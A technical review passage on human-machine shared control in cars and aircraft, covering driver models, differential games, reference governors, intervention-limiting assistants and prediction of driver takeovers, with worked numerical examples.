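Tests of language models suggest the same conclusion, although the interruptions are different. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models from five families partway through a problem, either by cutting their time short or by changing the information. Models that did well without interruption did not always do well when interrupted, and three recurring kinds of error accounted for much of the drop in performance.

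*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests programs that carry out tasks on websites by changing the user's request partway through and measuring the share of runs that achieve the new goal within a given number of further actions. A carmaker could similarly plot the share of drives in which the car is back on a steady, safe path one, two and five seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel, alongside the same measure for matched drives in which nobody touched it.

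## Controllers that predict the human response

Engineers have two main strategies for preparing a controller for human correction before it happens. One is to predict what the person will do and plan around it. The other is to design the controls so that the machine behaves acceptably whatever the person does. Prediction can perform better when the model of the person is right. The second strategy needs no such model, but it sacrifices some performance and depends on knowing the machine well.

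### Planning with a model of the driver

Many times a second, a predictive controller simulates the next second or two from the car's current state, tries various sequences of commands, and scores each outcome. It applies the first command of the best-scoring sequence, then starts again from the new state. If the simulation contains only the car, the controller treats a driver's pull on the wheel as an unexplained disturbance. Adding a driver model lets it forecast how hard the driver will pull and after what delay. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) cites a 2021 steering system by Lazcano and colleagues that combines predictive control with a driver model.

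Such a forecast would help when the motor is about to stop resisting. In the earlier example of a driver pushing hard against a spring-like motor, the wheel jumped another 14 degrees when the motor cut out. A controller that simulates the driver's delay would predict this jump and rank a gradual release above a sudden one.

But the same forecast can help the controller cancel the driver's correction. In the earlier cyclist example, the driver aimed for a wheel angle of 0.25 radians, an equally stiff lane keeper aimed for zero, and the wheel settled halfway. With a driver model, the lane keeper can calculate that aiming the motor at −0.25 will bring the wheel to zero. The driver then has to apply 2 newton metres of torque instead of 1, and the car gives the cyclist no extra room.

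The remedy is to include the disagreement in the cost function. If the function weights the squared distance from the driver's angle three times as heavily as the squared distance from the lane keeper's, the best wheel angle is 0.19 radians and the driver has to hold only 0.5 newton metres of torque. The driver model is the same in both cases, so accurate prediction does not by itself make a controller yield to the driver.

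### Two players on one wheel

A differential game models two players who act continuously on the same system, each to reduce its own cost. Varga uses one to describe a human and an automatic controller. A simplified version, with a single error $x$, is

$$\dot x = u_h + u_a, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty \left(q_i x^2 + u_i^2\right)dt$$

where $u_h$ and $u_a$ are the human's and the automation's corrections, and $q_i$ is the weight that player $i$'s cost gives to the error compared with effort. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own cost by changing only its own rule. In this game, each player then corrects in proportion to the error, with gains that satisfy

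$$k_h^2 + 2k_h k_a = q_h, \qquad k_a^2 + 2k_h k_a = q_a$$

If both weights are 9, either player alone would use a gain of 3. Together they use 1.73 each, and their total of 3.46 is well below the 6 that made the car swing ever wider in the earlier example of two correctors. The game therefore gives a reason people steer less firmly when something else is helping. But an equilibrium describes players who have already adjusted to each other, and neither this version nor Varga's includes a reaction delay, so stability in the game does not rule out oscillation on the road.

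If the driver tires and $q_h$ halves to 4.5, the equilibrium gains become 0.83 for the driver and 2.28 for the automation. The automation must detect the change in the driver to find its new gain. Varga calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the automation's best cost function depends on the human's, which changes in response to the automation.

Varga's method deals with this by repeating three steps while the machine is running. The software estimates the human's gains from recent errors and inputs, works out a cost function that would explain those gains, and then recalculates the automation's gains to suit an overall objective set by the engineers. Older measurements gradually lose weight. With the setting Varga used in simulation, a measurement's influence halves after 46 newer ones, or about two seconds at 25 measurements a second. With a longer memory, the software would detect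 changes late, but shortening it may keep the estimate from settling.

The application is a road-maintenance vehicle with a mechanical arm. A person controls the arm while the automation steers the vehicle. Halfway through a two-minute simulation, the weight the simulated human gave to the arm's position error dropped from 50 to 0.5, as it might if an operator lost concentration. After the drop, the arm's typical error was about eleven times smaller with adaptation than without. However, the simulated human followed exactly the kind of rule that the software was built to identify.

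Varga also ran a test with a real person using a joystick and a screen. In the section of the recording that Varga shows, the arm followed its path more closely with adaptation, but the paper reports neither the number of participants nor any statistics. Varga calls the test a proof of concept and plans a larger study. Varga acknowledges that the method needs the human to behave optimally and does not account for human variability. If the estimate of the human's gain is wrong, engineers need further analysis to show that the system stays stable.

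This could be a serious problem in a car, because a driver on a quiet, straight road makes few corrections and the software has little data from which to estimate their gain. The next large correction may come when the driver sees a cyclist, and the software would then be relying on an estimate made while the driver was barely steering.

### When both sides adapt

Suppose a task needs a total correction of 1, and the human and the machine each supply whatever the other left out last time:

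$$h_{t+1} = 1 - m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = 1 - h_t$$

If both begin by supplying 1, the total is 2. Each then calculates that the other is supplying everything needed and supplies nothing, so the total falls to 0. Next time both supply 1 again, although each rule would work perfectly with a partner whose contribution never changed.

Smaller adjustments help. If the human closes a share $\eta_h$ of the remaining gap $g$ each time and the machine closes a share $\eta_m$, then

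$$g_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_h - \eta_m)\,g_t$$

The gap shrinks toward zero only if the two shares add up to more than 0 and less than 2. The table starts from the same total of 2.

| What each side does | Total correction, round by round |
|---|---|
| Closes the whole gap | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Closes three quarters of it | 2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875 |
| Closes half of it | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Closes half of the gap from the round before | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, and then the same again |

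Halving the adjustment removes the oscillation immediately, but a delay of one round brings it back. Software that estimates a driver's behaviour from the last few seconds has such a delay, so it may have to adapt more slowly than it would without one.

The total can settle at 1 even when the work is divided unevenly between the human and the machine. If both start at zero, and the human closes 10% of the gap each round while the machine closes 50%, the machine ends up supplying five sixths of the correction. Neither rule moves the work back to the human. A machine that adapts quickly can therefore produce the kind of reliance seen in the haptic steering experiments, even if no one designed it to.

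Adaptive flight controllers have a related problem. Many adjust their gains until the aircraft responds to the pilot's commands like a reference model of ideal behaviour. The usual proof shows that the difference between the aircraft's response and the model's shrinks to zero. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) points out that this does not guarantee stability when a person supplies the commands. The pilot reacts to what the aircraft does, so the commands can grow without limit, and the reference model's response grows with them.

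For example, a perfectly adapted aircraft might turn at exactly the rate the stick commands, but its swings will still grow if the pilot corrects with a gain of 6 and a delay of 0.3 seconds. The quadrotor analysis therefore checks the outer loop separately, using a linear model of the human that includes a reaction delay.

A fixed human model omits the human's own adaptation. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) instead model a pilot who keeps adjusting until pilot and aircraft together behave as in the crossover model. Their proof requires the pilot's delay to be constant and below some limit. The theorem shows that this limit exists but does not give its value. They compared the model with data from people using a joystick and monitor. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) extends this line of work to an adaptive pilot operating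 an adaptive controller, and notes that some earlier studies let only the controller adapt.

### People change their strategy on purpose

These models treat human adaptation as an automatic adjustment of gains. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) found that people also reason about the assistance and choose a strategy to suit it. This is a problem for assistants that infer a person's goal from their inputs, because most assume people give the same inputs with or without help.

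In the first study, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into moving bubbles. Each person played once without help, once with their commands averaged with the assistant's, and once with the assistant fully controlling the ball and using their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. People popped more bubbles when they had more assistance.

Ten of the 24 players said they steered in a general direction when they had partial help, compared with three when they had none. With the assistant in full control, ten described pressing keys more or less at random. The key presses supported these accounts, since players changed direction less as assistance increased. An assistant that treated the random presses as evidence of a goal would have learned from noise that its own behaviour had produced.

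In the second study, 30 passers-by used a joystick to position a robot arm over a cup while the assistance pulled the arm towards three points where there was no cup. In the first four attempts, when the person's input and the assistance had equal weight, people picked up a cup 35% of the time. Everybody succeeded at least once in eight attempts, although more than half had an easier setting for the last four.

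Success against a false pull does not prove that people changed their strategy, because anyone who keeps correcting a visible error will partly cancel a steady pull. Better evidence is that several people described finding a position where the arm would stay still before lowering it. Others first moved the joystick just to see how the arm responded, which an assistant could easily mistake for movement towards a goal. The attempts came in two sets of four, and people picked up slightly more cups, 0.3 on average, in the last two attempts of the sets than in the first two. But no group used the arm without the false assistance, so some of this improvement may come from ordinary practice. The tasks were simple and most participants were students, and Aronson and Short caution that people may not adapt as well to more complex systems.

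In a second paper, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) treat the assistant as part of the machine the person must control. They analyse a common method mathematically, without participants. The assistant adds up evidence for each possible goal, so the longer a person has pursued one goal, the more contrary input it takes to switch to another. If evidence builds up at a constant rate, a driver who has stayed in lane for a minute would have to steer towards a different goal for another minute before the assistant's estimate of the goal changed.

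Aronson and Short suggest gradually discounting old evidence. If the total keeps 90% of its value at each step, it can never exceed 10 units, and 0.7 seconds of contrary steering is enough to reverse it. The drawback is that a driver who steers round a pothole for that long can also reverse it.

Their analysis also shows that an assistant in full control can move only towards the goals on its list, or to points between them. If the goals are the centre of the driver's lane and the centre of the lane to the left, 3.6 metres away, the car can settle 0.8 metres to the left to pass a cyclist, but only while the driver keeps the estimated probability of a lane change at 22%. No input would move the car right of its lane's centre, towards the verge, to let an ambulance through. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

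### Safe choices instead of predictions

A guarantee that holds for any human choice avoids these difficulties. Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, describe a controller that offers a set of allowed commands instead of a single one. The person can pick any command in the set, for any reason, and the system stays stable.

The method works by keeping the person's choice out of the feedback. Let $P(u)$ be the machine's response to the chosen command $u$. The measured output is $y = P(u) + w$, where $w$ is the effect of outside disturbances. The controller has a model of the machine, so it can calculate $P(u)$ and subtract it from the measurement. With a target $r$, its own suggestion is then

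$$v = K_e\big(r - y + P(u)\big) = K_e(r - w)$$

where $K_e$ is the controller's correction rule. The choice $u$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. The person's command affects the machine, but the controller does not react to that effect, so the two cannot drive each other into oscillation. The set of allowed commands consists of $v$ and a range around it.

Letting the person change the controller's suggestion reduces accuracy. In the simplest case, where the machine's gain and the controller's are both 1 and the person may change the suggestion by up to 20%, up to 20% of a steady disturbance remains uncorrected. In Inoue and Gupta's numerical example, which used a simulated decision-maker and no human participants, the controller alone fully cancels a disturbance that would otherwise shift the output by 3.5. They allow up to 0.2 of that shift to remain, about 6%, so that the decision-maker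 can choose commands that suit it better.

The controller can also learn which choices the decision-maker prefers and reshape the set to match, while keeping the same limit on the remaining disturbance. If it learns the wrong preference, the set becomes less useful but the system stays stable, whereas a wrong estimate of the human in Varga's method can affect stability.

The guarantee holds only if the machine is stable by itself and the model describes it correctly. A car's position in the lane is not stable by itself, because if the wheel is held slightly to the left, the car keeps drifting further left. Engineers would first need to add an inner loop that holds the car at a set distance from the lane centre, and the driver could then choose that distance. If the model is wrong, for example because the tyres are worn, the subtraction is incomplete and part of the driver's choice returns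 to the loop.

In Inoue and Gupta's examples, the width of the set is proportional to the controller's own command, so a lane keeper with nothing to correct would offer the driver no choice, even with a cyclist ahead. A set of fixed width would avoid this, and a stable machine's response would still be limited.

### Governors

A reference governor also limits commands instead of predicting a person's goals. It sits in front of a controller and checks whether the requested target would eventually break a limit, such as the greatest safe steering speed. If it would, the governor moves the target only part of the way:

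$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \kappa\,(r_t - v_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the requested target, $v_t$ is the target the governor passes to the controller, and $\kappa$ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the forecast stays within all the limits. If the requested target jumps from 0 to 0.4 and $\kappa$ is 0.5 for two steps in a row, the controller receives 0.2 and then 0.3.

This method works when a person sets a target and a machine steers, but it cannot be applied directly when the person steers, because the governor cannot change the angle the driver intends. In *Inner-Loop Reference Governor Design with an Application to Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Kalabić and Di Cairano (2018) address this with a software copy of the driver. The governor limits the copy's target, and the copy's output steers the car. A correction term continually adjusts the copy towards the real driver's behaviour at a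 rate $\lambda$, so the driver's input eventually determines the steering.

They tested the idea in simulation on a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between steering wheel and road wheels, and modeled the driver with a simple control formula. The simulated driver tried to turn the road wheels by 0.45 radians (26 degrees). With $\lambda = 1$, the turn took about four seconds to settle, and the driver's torque peaked at about twice its normal value. The limits on speed and acceleration alone would allow this turn in about 0.7 seconds, so most of the delay comes from how slowly the copy gives way. A larger $\lambda$ shortens the delay but makes the governor enforce the limits less strictly.

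The torque rose because the simulated driver kept adding effort while the wheels were short of the desired angle. A real driver might do the same, and would then be applying too much torque when the wheels caught up. The simulation also exceeded the limits slightly, because the copy did not match the driver exactly. A governor inside the steering loop therefore still depends on predicting the human, and the simulation does not show how this one performs with real drivers.

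### Assistants that limit their own interventions

An assistant can also reduce conflict by intervening less often. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2022) trains assistants by reward and counts every replaced human action as an intervention. One version has a budget, such as 50 interventions per attempt, after which it must accept whatever the human does. Another loses $\lambda$ points for each intervention (a different $\lambda$ from the governor's). If $\lambda$ is 5, the assistant should override an action when doing so would gain 8 points, but not when it would gain 3.

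The right penalty is hard to guess, so a third version adjusts it automatically. For a target rate of 10%, each intervention raises the penalty by nine units, and each step without an intervention lowers it by one. These changes cancel out when the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten.

Tan and colleagues tested the assistants in two video games with simulated players, such as an expert that took a random action 25% of the time. In Super Mario, the penalty version came close to the best possible score while replacing 21% of the player's actions. The budget version did very badly with a slow player, who took so many extra steps that the budget ran out. The self-adjusting version tended to intervene often whatever its target, so it did not suit a user who wanted very little help.

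A low intervention rate does not ensure that a controller intervenes at the right times. A lane keeper that acts once a month could still act while the driver is passing a cyclist, and one that has used up its allowed interventions would not help a sleeping driver.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that replaces a person's action only if its own would be better for every goal the person might have. A driver who moves left may want to pass a cyclist, change lanes or turn. The assistant allows the movement if it is the better choice for at least one of these goals. It intervenes if the driver steers towards a wall, because that is worse for all of them.

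McMahan and colleagues prove that this assistance does not make a near-optimal operator worse, and that with it a very poor operator does at least as well as the assistant would. The comparison depends on an expert network's estimates of how well each action will turn out, and on the list of goals. If nobody has listed "leave room for the cyclist", the assistant may rate the driver's steering as worse for every listed goal and override it. Because the rule sets no minimum benefit, the assistant also intervenes when an action is only slightly worse for every goal. A penalty for intervening would prevent this.

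The tests paired the assistant with simulated operators on a robot arm and a lunar lander, and with people on the lunar lander. The same intervention rule improved the performance of eight participants. They preferred it to flying alone and to an assistant that was always active, and said it left them more autonomy. Their responses are better evidence about acceptance than simulated operators can give, although people risk nothing by experimenting with an assistant in a video game.

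### Anticipating an intervention

If a car could predict that its driver was about to pull the wheel, it could soften the steering or move over first. But interventions are rare compared with the number of moments when one could happen. Suppose a driver intervenes once every ten minutes, and a predictor checks every second. It detects 95% of coming interventions and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the other seconds. That is about six false alarms every ten minutes, so only about one alarm in seven will be correct.

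The response to an alarm therefore has to do little harm when the alarm is false. Lowering the wheel's stiffness for two seconds is acceptable if the car is well inside its lane, but handing over control is too disruptive because an inattentive driver would face about 36 unnecessary takeovers an hour.

A controller also needs to predict how the driver will act, not only when. *Driver-WM* (2026) describes a world model (a trained network that forecasts how a situation will develop) of the driver in a Level 2 or Level 3 car. It gives the example of two drivers with the same predicted takeover time, one of whom regains control smoothly while the other hesitates or over-corrects. The model therefore predicts the driver's posture, hand movements and attention over time, accounting for the traffic outside. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*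 (2026) concentrates on the start of a takeover and models a driver whose reasoning is limited.

The car's actions affect the driver's response, and *Driver-WM* gives gentle and sudden braking as examples. A planner could use the model's forecasts of that response to compare the two before choosing one. But the model does not drive the car, and the paper leaves this use of the forecasts to future planners. To show a benefit on the road, researchers would need to have the same drivers take over from a car with such a planner and from one without, then compare the cars' paths.

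Acting on correct forecasts would also make the predictor harder to retrain. Suppose it forecasts that the driver will pull left to avoid a cyclist, and the car moves left first. The driver then has no reason to pull, so the log shows a predicted intervention that never happened. Retraining on that log would train the predictor to expect no correction in such situations, and the car would go back to passing too close. Engineers could flag the cases where the car acted on a forecast and exclude them from the retraining data. They could also have the car withhold its early move in a random share of cases, provided its original path was safe, and record whether the driver intervened.
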